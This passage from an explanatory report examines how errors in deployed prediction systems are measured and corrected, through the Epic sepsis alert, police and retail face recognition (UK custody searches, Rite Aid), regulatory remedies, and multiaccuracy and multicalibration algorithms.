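The disagreement over ground truth was more substantial. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis at some point during a stay, but it is a poor guide to when the sepsis began, and so to whether an alert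 came early enough to help.

Later tests mostly supported the critics. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering more than 900,000 people and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs ranged across hospitals from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a 2023 study found that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the model in two county emergency departments, where it also performed poorly.

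### The revised model

Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a set of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own records. Epic also changed the label from billing codes to Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and new organ dysfunction.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far, covering 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. Its first author also led the 2021 study. Version 2 triggered the alerts while version 1 silently scored the same patients, so differences between patients can't explain the result.

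Version 2 had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 depending on the health system, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the false discovery rate was between 74% and 87% for version 2, and between 86% and 93% for version 1. Version 2 also still performed well when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician had first ordered antibiotics, a body fluid culture or a lactate test, all signs that staff already suspected sepsis. Version 1 did not, as it had used antibiotics as an input and so partly predicted sepsis from a doctor's existing suspicion.

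Those false discovery rates count a whole hospital stay as one prediction, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces their number but doesn't make any single alert more reliable.

The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises against relying on a score in the first hour if there is no blood count yet, and the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that window. Those patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, so the model would have warned of only about 42% of all cases there. The threshold needed to catch 60% of the included cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four health systems, so a hospital has good reason not to copy another's threshold.

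Many hospitals have not adopted the correction. Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using version 2 in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

The new label shares a weakness with the cost label, since both depend on the care patients receive. The study counted an infection as suspected only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so untreated sepsis counted as no sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no major differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those associated with sepsis rates. But if staff were slower to suspect sepsis in one group, the test would count some of the cases they missed as no sepsis. The AUC within a group would also stay the same if the model scored everyone in that group too low, since their order would not change. Comparing outcomes at equal scores, as in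 the care-management audit, would reveal that error.

### How a useful alert spoils the data

An alert can make a correct prediction look wrong by prompting treatment that prevents sepsis. A patient arrives with a dangerous pattern of vital signs and blood results, and the model gives a high score. A nurse sees the alert, a doctor starts treatment early, and the patient's organs never begin to fail. The hospital's record shows the dangerous pattern without sepsis. Anyone who later tests the model on these records will count the alert as a false positive, and a model retrained on them will underestimate the danger of the pattern.

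Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without an alert. Staff respond, and early treatment prevents sepsis in 20 of the 40.

| | Without alerts | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 40 | 20 |
| No sepsis | 60 | 80 |
| Apparent false discovery rate | 60% | 80% |

The 20 patients who benefited most from the model appear in the records as false alarms. If treatment had worked for all 40, the records would show 100 false alarms.

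Suppose the hospital then retrains the model on these records. A well-calibrated model would give such patients a score of 20%, which is correct for people who receive an alert and prompt treatment. But a doctor wants to know the risk if nobody intervenes, and the score understates that. If the hospital sends alerts only for scores above 30%, similar patients will no longer trigger one, and their sepsis rate will return to 40 in every 100.

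Alerts can also distort the label in the opposite direction. A patient whose kidneys are failing for a reason other than sepsis may get a culture and antibiotics because of a false alarm, and so meet the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated version 2's accuracy. They are somewhat reassured because sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels and version 2 replaced an existing alert.

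Neither point is conclusive. If alerts prevented ten cases and turned ten false alarms into recorded sepsis, the total would stay the same but 20 records would be wrong. The historical rates also come from years when version 1 was sending alerts. Only version 2's alerts reached staff during the study, so any tests they prompted would bring the labels closer to version 2's predictions than to version 1's. The researchers would have preferred to run both models silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. The researchers say the general problem is widely recognised but has "no standard solution".

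### What happens after retraining

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) simulated the problem with records from about 130,000 critical care patients in New York and Boston.

In the main experiment, they divided records from a Boston hospital into ten periods and trained a model on one period to predict death in intensive care. They then simulated its use in the next period. For a chosen share of the deaths it correctly predicted, they changed the outcome to survival, as if an alert had saved the patient. They retrained the model with those changes and repeated the process.

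The threshold was set to catch 90% of deaths. When alerts saved only 5% of the patients whose deaths the model had predicted, one round of retraining raised the false positive rate from 56% to 73%. The rate averaged 52% over all rounds, compared with 40% without alerts. It averaged 59% when alerts saved half of those patients.

A tenfold increase in lives saved does surprisingly little further damage. The simulation also assumed that doctors neglected 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as low risk, and it recorded those patients as dying. This may explain part of the initial jump. Among 1,000 patients with a 10% death rate, neglect would change about four records, roughly as many as preventing 5% of deaths would. Those four could do more harm, because a model that must catch 90% of deaths has to lower its threshold to include patients who looked healthy. Vaid and colleagues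 say that retraining damages the model even without neglect, but these figures include the effect of neglect.

Using one model can also contaminate the data used to train another. In a second experiment, using a model that predicted kidney injury prevented some injuries and the deaths that would have followed. A new model, trained on those records to predict death, had a false positive rate of 42% when using the first model prevented 5% of the injuries it predicted, compared with 37% when it prevented none. A hospital's data for building a mortality model can therefore be contaminated even if the hospital has never used one.

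A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers a patient whom a model wrongly predicts will die. If the doctor trusts the model and offers palliative care instead of treatment, the patient may die, and the false alarm is then recorded as a correct prediction. Testing the model on those records would make it look better than it is, whereas prevented outcomes make a model look worse.

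The team simulated this on 31,269 intensive care stays and updated the model repeatedly. After each update they reset the threshold to keep the false positive rate at a fixed level, such as 20%, but they had to calculate that rate from records in which some false alarms now counted as correct. On clean test data, the actual false positive rate kept rising. In one experiment, the model still ranked patients in nearly the same order, so the AUC hardly moved and a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem.

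Never updating the model is also risky. A model trained on the first two years of data and then left unchanged did much worse than one the team kept updating when the new data were clean, but better when they were contaminated. Adam and colleagues call their simulation a worst case, and the damage was smaller when clinicians did not always follow the model.

The two simulations are based on opposite assumptions about what an alert does, and both assumptions can hold in the same hospital. In related comments on a later study of clinical prediction, collected by the Science Media Centre, Ibrahim Habli of the University of York warned against judging a technology only by its accuracy, without considering who it is for and in what situations.

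### Clean data and its price

The least intrusive remedy is to record what staff did after each alert. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid as urging hospitals to start tracking the patients whom predictions affect. Without such records, nobody can tell a false alarm from a successful intervention. But keeping them takes staff time, and they can't show whether a treated patient who stays well would have stayed well without treatment.

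Developers can use the record in two ways when they retrain. They can add the action as an input, but in Vaid and colleagues' simulations the models gave it too much weight and did worse on new patients. Or they can drop the patients whose doctors acted on an alert. This creates a new form of selective labels, because the flagged patients who remain are those staff chose not to treat, and they were probably healthier. In the simulated retraining, neither approach brought the false positive rate back to normal.

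If a hospital hasn't recorded what staff did, it may have to drop every flagged patient from the data. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, this was the best realistic option. It worked almost as well as removing only the corrupted records, which is possible only when a researcher has created the corruption. But dropping every flagged patient also discards most of the seriously ill ones, whose records are the most important for training the model.

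A hospital can get cleaner data by holding out some patients at random. The model scores them as usual, but staff see no alert and rely on their own judgement. In the earlier example, the hospital might hide the alerts for 100 out of every 1,000 flagged patients. About 40 of the 100 would develop sepsis, enough to estimate the true rate to within about ten percentage points. But alerts would have prevented sepsis in 20 of those 40. That is a serious harm to accept for a better training set, which would benefit other patients.

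Adam and colleagues doubt that clinics would accept randomised decisions, since doctors could lose trust in a system that treats two similar patients differently. Withholding alerts for some patients is easier to defend when nobody knows whether the alerts help. That is arguably the case for Epic's second version, since the 2026 study did not set out to measure its effect on deaths. If the alerts don't help patients, hiding some does them no harm and spares staff some interruptions. A hospital could also introduce alerts one ward at a time, or run a new model for a while before showing anyone its scores. Both designs delay a possible benefit, and they provide data unaffected by the alerts only until the alerts reach everyone.

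### Updates approved in advance

A developer that wants to correct a medical model may also need a regulator's permission. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI-enabled medical devices before they go on sale, and a significant change can require a new application. A manufacturer can avoid a separate application for every planned update by submitting a predetermined change control plan with the original application.

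The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking approval each time. Changes outside the plan may still need a new submission, and the guidance explains when they do (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

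The FDA published draft guidance on predetermined change control plans in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). The current version dates from August 2025. It covers devices that go through the agency's three main review routes, so a hospital tool outside those routes is not reviewed under it.

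Approval in advance makes it easier to correct a model quickly, but the FDA has to judge the test before anyone has seen the new data. Suppose a manufacturer plans to retrain a sepsis model every year on the latest hospital records and release the new version if its AUC has not fallen. The simulations suggest that such a model could pass while its false positive rate rose. A sounder plan would state how the manufacturer will identify patients whose treatment changed because of an alert, and would test each update on records that the alerts had not affected.

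## Face recognition errors and who acts on them

Errors in face recognition are comparatively easy to prove, because whether two photographs show the same person doesn't depend on the software's answer. A sepsis alert, by contrast, can change whether a patient falls ill. Correcting face recognition errors has often been harder than proving them, because the people who find them rarely control the software or its settings.

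### Naming the vendors

In the late 2010s several companies sold software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. This differs from recognising who someone is, but it is still an inference about a person. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three of these products, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese service Face++.

They first showed that earlier tests could have missed high error rates for darker-skinned people because two standard collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, who made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. On the second collection, a product that misclassified 1% of lighter-skinned people and 20% of darker-skinned people would have had an overall error rate below 4%.

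The researchers therefore assembled a more balanced collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, with photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. They graded skin type on a scale that dermatologists use and broke the results down by gender and skin type together. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and was as low as 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Amsterdam's tables covered one characteristic at a time, so they could not have shown a gap like this.

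The audit named the companies, and Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested their products on the same benchmark in *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. No company had started above 34.7%, so all three must have ended at or below 17%, and the most improved at or below 4.3%. Overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

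The second audit added Amazon and Kairos. Amazon's software misclassified 8.66% of all faces and 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and the figures for Kairos were 6.60% and 22.50%. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was close to the worst result in the first audit.

This is fairly good evidence that publicity made the named companies act, especially since all three updated their products quickly. But there is no earlier measurement for Amazon or Kairos, so their errors may have been falling too. The researchers also didn't choose which companies to name at random, and five companies are too few to rule out other differences between them as the explanation.

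The second audit also couldn't show how well the new versions would work on other photographs. A vendor that knew it would face the same benchmark could improve on clear portraits of politicians without improving much on poorly lit snapshots. The results don't show how well any of these companies' software could identify a suspect, either. In *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (2023), Raji and Buolamwini wrote that the real-world effects of audits were still hard to understand.

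### Accuracy since then

Face recognition has improved a great deal since both audits. NIST, the US standards institute, regularly tests algorithms that vendors submit. Its 2019 study of demographic differences used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. When algorithms searched a database of 1.6 million US mugshots, they tended to produce more false positives for African American women. But this was not true of every algorithm, and the most equitable were also among the most accurate, according to *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019).

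In slides with results up to 2026, NIST's Grother describes "broad durable gains" in accuracy. In August 2026 the French company Idemia ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot search tests, one of which used a database of 12 million people. ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026) adds that the company cut its errors in identifying visa applicants by more than 40% compared with its 2025 entry.

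Error rates can differ greatly between groups even when errors are rare. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* tracks how false positives and false negatives vary by age, sex and race. With the system that performed best as of March 2025, false positives were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50, a figure that CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) takes from the Federation of American Scientists. This ratio doesn't show how common the errors are. If the rate for the men were one in a million, the rate for the women would be about one in 2,800, which might not matter for unlocking a phone but would matter a great deal in a search through millions of faces.

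Grother also warns in the slides about organisations that keep using old algorithms. The British police did this, using version 5.5 of a product from the German company Cognitec when version 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec said its later versions had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias.

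### The British police search

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people taken in custody. To identify someone in a video still, an officer can have software compare the face with these photographs. The software scores each photograph for similarity and returns a list of the best matches, which may leave out any that score below a set threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 25,000 searches a month. The Home Office, the UK interior ministry, describes the matches as intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator and an investigating officer must each compare the faces, and the investigating officer must look for other evidence before acting.

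The ministry commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, and the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the method. The testers used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were police cadets or came from acting and extras agencies, and a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs. The database was divided equally by sex and among Asian, Black and White people.

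In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer, which the software should have found. In another 3,914, it contained none, so any match was wrong. The testers knew who every volunteer was, so their ground truth was unusually reliable. The table shows how often the software missed volunteers who were in the database and how often it returned a match for those who weren't.

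| Threshold | Missed, everyone | Wrong match, everyone | Black women | Black men | Asian people | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 18.6% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 43.7% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

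A single threshold controls both missed matches and wrong matches. Two photographs of one person usually get a higher score than photographs of two different people, but the scores overlap. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 would find 5 more people in every 1,000 searches for someone in the database. It would also produce wrong matches in 104 more of every 1,000 searches for someone who isn't in the database.

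The software gave higher similarity scores to pairs of photos of different Black women than to pairs of photos of different White men, so the same threshold produced far more false matches for Black women. A separate threshold for each group could even out the false match rates, but an operator would then have to guess the race and sex of the person in the picture.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated wrong matches in the test, but the software then missed 13% of Black people, 9% of White people and 2% of Asian people. A missed match may benefit a culprit but harm the victim of the crime, and the police also use the system to identify missing and dead people.

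At a threshold of 0.80, Black women had wrong matches almost 100 times as often as White women. That ratio is imprecise, because the figure for White women seems to come from a single wrong match in about 800 searches, but the rates clearly differ. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 cuts the ratio to about five but widens the gap from 10 percentage points to 57, so anyone who judged the bias by the ratio alone would think it had shrunk.

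### Who bears a wrong match

A wrong match directly affects someone in the database, not the person in the video still. The matched person may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. They usually belong to the same demographic group as the person in the still, so the burden on each group also depends on whom the police search for.

The National Physical Laboratory estimated how wrong matches would be distributed across groups by adjusting its results to match recent arrests in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the people wrongly returned as the best match, although they accounted for only about 1% of the arrests. White men would make up 29%, compared with 69% of the arrests. The laboratory says the choice of people to search for can affect the outcome more than bias in the algorithm does. The searches are held fixed in these figures,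 so the differences between each group's share of arrests and of wrong matches come mainly from the algorithm.

The test probably also understates how often wrong matches occur in practice. If each comparison with a different person has the same small probability f of exceeding the threshold, and the comparisons are independent, then in a database of N photographs:

Probability of at least one wrong match = 1 − (1 − f)^N

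The police database is about 106 times as large as the one in the test. At a threshold of 0.85, the overall rate of 0.2% would become 1 − 0.998^106, or about 19%. This is a rough estimate, since comparisons aren't fully independent and the police database has a different mix of people. But even if Black women make up only 1% of the police database, which was their share of arrests, it would contain about 190,000 photographs of them, compared with 30,000 in the test.

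### The threshold goes up and comes down

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Citing internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

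The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The documents described a loss of "operational effectiveness", and forces said that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit".

The drop in matches alone does not show that the police lost useful leads. Suppose the new threshold worked as 0.90 did in the test, finding 92% of the people who were in the database. If 14% of searches returned a match, then at most about 15% of searches were for someone in the database. At least 41 of the 56 matches per 100 searches at the old threshold would then have been wrong, and nearly all the matches the police lost would have been false leads.

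The police may still have had a point, because the higher threshold could have removed many correct matches. The volunteers' photographs were in focus and generally of good quality, although the lighting varied, whereas a blurred image from a security camera can give a lower score even when the match is correct. The council could have settled the question by sampling the matches that disappeared and checking how many had led to a confirmed identification. Without that check, it could weigh the measured reduction in bias only against a count of leads that did not separate right from wrong.

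The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using. But according to the Home Office summary, the software found the right person in over 99% of test searches at the police's setting. In the laboratory's table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The summary describes the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances", which understates it if those circumstances include the setting in everyday use.

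Essex Police (2026) acted differently with another system, which scans faces in live video. After a Cambridge study, the force paused its use of the system until the National Physical Laboratory's results arrived three months later. The laboratory found no statistically significant bias at the three thresholds it tested.

### Relying on officers to catch the errors

The Home Office argued that human review reduced the risk to the public, and the police reissued their training and guidance. But the laboratory had tested only the algorithm, so its results did not show how many wrong matches officers catch. Catching them is also hard, because the software picks out the most similar faces among millions.

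Wrongful arrests in the United States show how the review can fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented cases linked to face recognition as of March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

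British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from the database searches by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a wrong match. The police inspectorate has since examined the searches at the Home Office's request. According to CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, the inspectorate found that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches and that forces did not always record their use of the system. The absence of reported wrongful arrests is therefore weak evidence that there were none. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match.

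Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in the week before it published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) on 5 December 2025. In the statement, its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said the technology had gone into use "without adequate safeguards". In November 2026 the government announced new laws and an independent watchdog for such technology in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

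### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office bought a new algorithm from Idemia instead of simply raising the threshold on the old one. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same volunteers and photographs. Idemia's scores use a different scale from the old algorithm's. At any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981, the software found every volunteer who was in the database and produced no wrong matches, so its error rates did not differ between groups.

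This is a large improvement, but a perfect score means the test was too easy to show where the algorithm starts to fail. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. Even if the algorithm wrongly matched 5% of Black women, testing a random sample of 60 would produce no wrong matches about one time in 20.

The results at a deliberately low threshold of 2,010 are more informative about bias, because the algorithm returned wrong matches in 5% of searches, enough for the laboratory to compare groups. The only statistically significant differences were by age, with a rate of 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those over 41. At a very high threshold, the algorithm missed Black people more often than White or Asian people. The police could therefore bring back some disparities by choosing a poor threshold, and the range of thresholds that worked on clear photographs may not suit blurred ones.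 NIST's tests with 12 million people give some reassurance about performance on a large database.

The Home Office planned to try the new algorithm in police work in early 2026. When an MP asked in March when forces would receive it, the minister began by mentioning the pending inspection (Jones, 2026, *Police*). It is unclear whether the police have completed the switch. A convincing second test would use real police images and the full database, and would record what officers did with each match.

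### Rite Aid's unrecorded errors

Rite Aid used face recognition in some pharmacies to look for people it had identified as shoplifters or other wrongdoers. When the system reported a match, staff sometimes confronted the customer or told them to leave. In one case they searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, brought a case against the company in December 2023, and Rite Aid settled it.

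According to the complaint, Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, and it filled the database with tens of thousands of poor-quality images, some from security cameras and social media. The company also had no effective procedure for tracking how often matches were wrong or what staff did in response (FTC, 2023). It later switched to software with a way to report a "bad match" and told employees to use it, but did not check whether they did. Its training materials barely mentioned false positives or left them out.

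EPIC's *FTC’s Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* notes that employees still recorded thousands of false matches. But that number isn't enough to calculate an error rate. If staff reported 3,000 false matches among 4,000 alerts, at least 75% of the alerts were wrong. If there were 100,000 alerts, the known share would be 3%, but the true share could be far higher because staff may not have reported every false match.

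Some errors were obvious without reports from staff. The system sometimes matched customers to suspects from thousands of miles away, or flagged the same person at several locations, according to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*. A simple program could have searched the alerts for the same person flagged in distant shops within an hour. It would have caught only a fraction of the errors, but it could have done so without knowing who the customers were.

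The complaint also says that false positives were more likely in shops in mainly Black or Asian areas than in mainly White ones. Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition* adds that the company instructed employees not to tell customers about the system. This removed another source of ground truth, since a customer who knew about the match could have disproved it by showing identification.

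Rite Aid replied that it had piloted the system in a limited number of shops and had stopped using it more than three years earlier, before the investigation began. The company settled, so no court tested the allegations.

### Deleting the models

The order bans Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. If the company later uses another biometric surveillance system, it must test the system for accuracy and bias, and stop using it if it can't control the risks. The order also requires independent assessments, but these cover information security and might not reveal a wrong match. The chief executive must certify each year that the company is complying.

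The company must also tell customers clearly when a shop uses such technology, and notify people individually when it adds them to a database or acts against them because of a match. Individual notice is more useful for finding errors, because a customer can't learn from a sign at the entrance that the system has mistaken her for somebody else.

The most unusual requirement is that Rite Aid delete the photographs and videos it used, along with "any data, models, or algorithms derived from" them (Inside Privacy, *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*). The requirement includes models because training transfers information from photographs into a model's parameters, so a company that deleted only the photographs would keep much of what it had gained from collecting them. Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy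 group, approved of the requirement in *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* and called it a warning to other companies.

How much deletion removes depends on how the system was built. Face recognition software typically uses a model that a vendor trained on other people's faces. The shop adds its own photographs of suspects, and the model converts each into a list of numbers, called a template, to compare with customers' faces. Deleting the photographs and templates destroys the shop's list of suspects. But a model that the vendor never trained on those photographs isn't derived from them, so other shops can go on using it with the same errors.

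Deletion alone also does nothing for people whom staff have already accused. It could even make them harder to find if the company destroys the photographs and match records before anyone has worked out who was wrongly flagged. A regulator that wanted both remedies could order the company to identify and notify those people before deleting the data.

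## Turning a reported error into a model update

An auditor who finds that face recognition software fails for one group usually has to wait for the vendor to fix it. Since 2017, computer scientists have developed algorithms that take such a finding as input and return a corrected model. Many of these algorithms correct the original model's output without changing the model itself, so an organisation can use them on software without seeing its inner workings.

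### Shifting the scores of one group

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) sets out the basic method. A person's residual is the actual outcome minus the prediction. An auditor, which can be a person or a program, looks for a group whose average residual is clearly above or below zero. The algorithm adds that average to the prediction for everyone in the group, and the auditor searches again.

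Suppose a welfare model gives foreign-born applicants an average score of 30%, but only 20% of their applications contain a mistake. The average residual is −10 points, so the update lowers each of their scores by 10 points. If the office investigates anyone who scores above 20%, it will no longer investigate a foreign-born applicant whose score drops from 25% to 15%.

A model is multiaccurate if no group in a chosen collection has an average residual larger than a set tolerance. The groups can overlap, so the collection can include women, migrants and migrant women. Amsterdam's reweighting balanced only nationality, so it did not guarantee such a limit for migrant women.

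### Why the updates come to an end

The process eventually finishes, even though correcting the model's predictions for one group can make its predictions for another less accurate. The proof relies on tracking the model's mean squared error, the average of the squared residuals.

Let y be 1 if a person has the outcome and 0 if not, let f be the predicted probability, and let r be the group's average residual. After the update, each member's prediction is f + r, and the group's mean squared error becomes:

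Average of (y − f − r)² = average of (y − f)² − 2r × average of (y − f) + r²

The average of (y − f) is r, so the last two terms add up to −r². The update therefore lowers the group's mean squared error by r². If the group makes up a share γ of the population, the population's error falls by γr². An algorithm that corrects a group only when |r| is at least α lowers the population's error by at least γα² with each correction.

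Mean squared error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(γα²) updates. For groups that make up at least 10% of the population and a tolerance of 5 points, the limit is 4,000. A model that starts by predicting 50% for everyone has an error of 0.25, which brings the limit down to 1,000. (If a shift would push a prediction below 0% or above 100%, the algorithm stops at the boundary, which only brings the prediction closer to the outcome.)

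The argument also shows that these corrections don't reduce overall accuracy, at least as measured by squared error. A correction for one group can still make predictions worse for an overlapping group. The finished model is guaranteed only to have every group's average residual within the tolerance.

### Multicalibration

An average can hide errors that cancel out. If a model scores half of a group of 100 people at 10% and the other half at 50%, but 30% of each half have the outcome, the average prediction matches the actual rate of 30%. The group therefore passes a multiaccuracy audit, although every score is 20 points away from that rate.

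Multicalibration requires the model to be calibrated within every group in the collection. The algorithm checks each combination of a group and a narrow range of scores, and shifts only the predictions in that combination. In the example, it would raise scores of 10% to 30% and lower scores of 50% to 30%.

These combinations contain fewer people than whole groups, so each update achieves less and the process can take longer. If each score range has width λ, the limit on the number of updates is proportional to 1/(α³λγ). Ignoring constant factors, when α, λ and γ are all 0.1, the limit is 100,000 updates, compared with 1,000 for multiaccuracy.

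Finding the next group to correct can also be hard. A collection of every combination of four features may contain millions of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the search is in general as hard as a learning problem that nobody expects to solve quickly. Practical versions therefore use a simple program that searches the residuals for patterns and may miss complicated ones.

A multicalibrated model can still have unequal false positive rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Accurate predictions may produce more false positives among Ashkenazi people, and lowering their scores to prevent this would make the predictions less accurate. This is a good reason to accept unequal rates when the prediction helps the person who receives it, but a weaker one in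 a welfare investigation, where a false positive burdens someone who did nothing wrong.

### Experiments with multiaccuracy

*Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) presents a practical correction algorithm called Multiaccuracy Boost. It needs the original model's predictions and a fairly small set of people with known outcomes. A simple second model, such as a small decision tree, is trained to predict the residuals (the differences between predictions and outcomes) from people's features. If it succeeds, the original model is making systematic mistakes, and the algorithm shifts the predictions to reduce them. It repeats this on the new residuals until no pattern above a set tolerance remains. The algorithm also searches separately among people with positive and negative predictions, because false positives and false negatives can have different causes.

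The main experiment recreated the conditions of *Gender Shades*. The researchers trained a model to guess gender from more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and it was right 98.4% of the time on similar photographs. They then took the 1,270 parliamentarians from the *Gender Shades* benchmark, used 855 for the correction and tested the result on the other 415. The algorithm received no information about skin type. For comparison, the researchers also retrained the last two layers of the original network on the same 855 faces, which requires access to the model's internals.

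| Error rate | Original model | Multiaccuracy Boost | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Darker-skinned men | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 5.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Everyone | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% |

This is a large improvement from fewer than 900 photographs. Retraining did even better, though its advantage shrank and sometimes disappeared with fewer faces. The increase for darker-skinned men is from one mistake to three, which could easily be chance. Like the vendors' retest, the experiment can't show how well the correction would work on other photographs.

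A second experiment used a larger collection in which 79% of the faces were men's. The error rate for women fell from 23.1% to 11.3%, but the rate for men rose from 0.7% to 3.2%. On the 6,880 test faces, that means about 170 fewer mistakes about women and 135 more about men. Kim and colleagues report that overall error fell from 5.4% to 4.1%, but 4.1% can't be right, because the rates they report for non-Black people (4.9%) and Black people (6.0%) are both higher. Weighting the groups by size gives about 4.9%.

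Under a guarantee that the researchers call "do no harm", the error rate in any group the auditor can identify will be at most three times its original level, plus an allowance that depends on the tolerance. A group's error rate can therefore more than triple without violating the guarantee. Kim and colleagues consider the bound very pessimistic, but men's errors in this experiment more than quadrupled.

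In two further tests, the correction made no group worse off. In the first, which used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, the error rate fell from 19.3% to 14.7%, and predictions improved for every combination of race and sex that the researchers checked. In the second, which used real health records with an invented disease, the error rate for older women fell from 36.8% to 26.5%. In both tests, the algorithm did better than separate models trained for each group on the same small sample, even though it wasn't given people's group membership.

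### Paying outsiders to find the group

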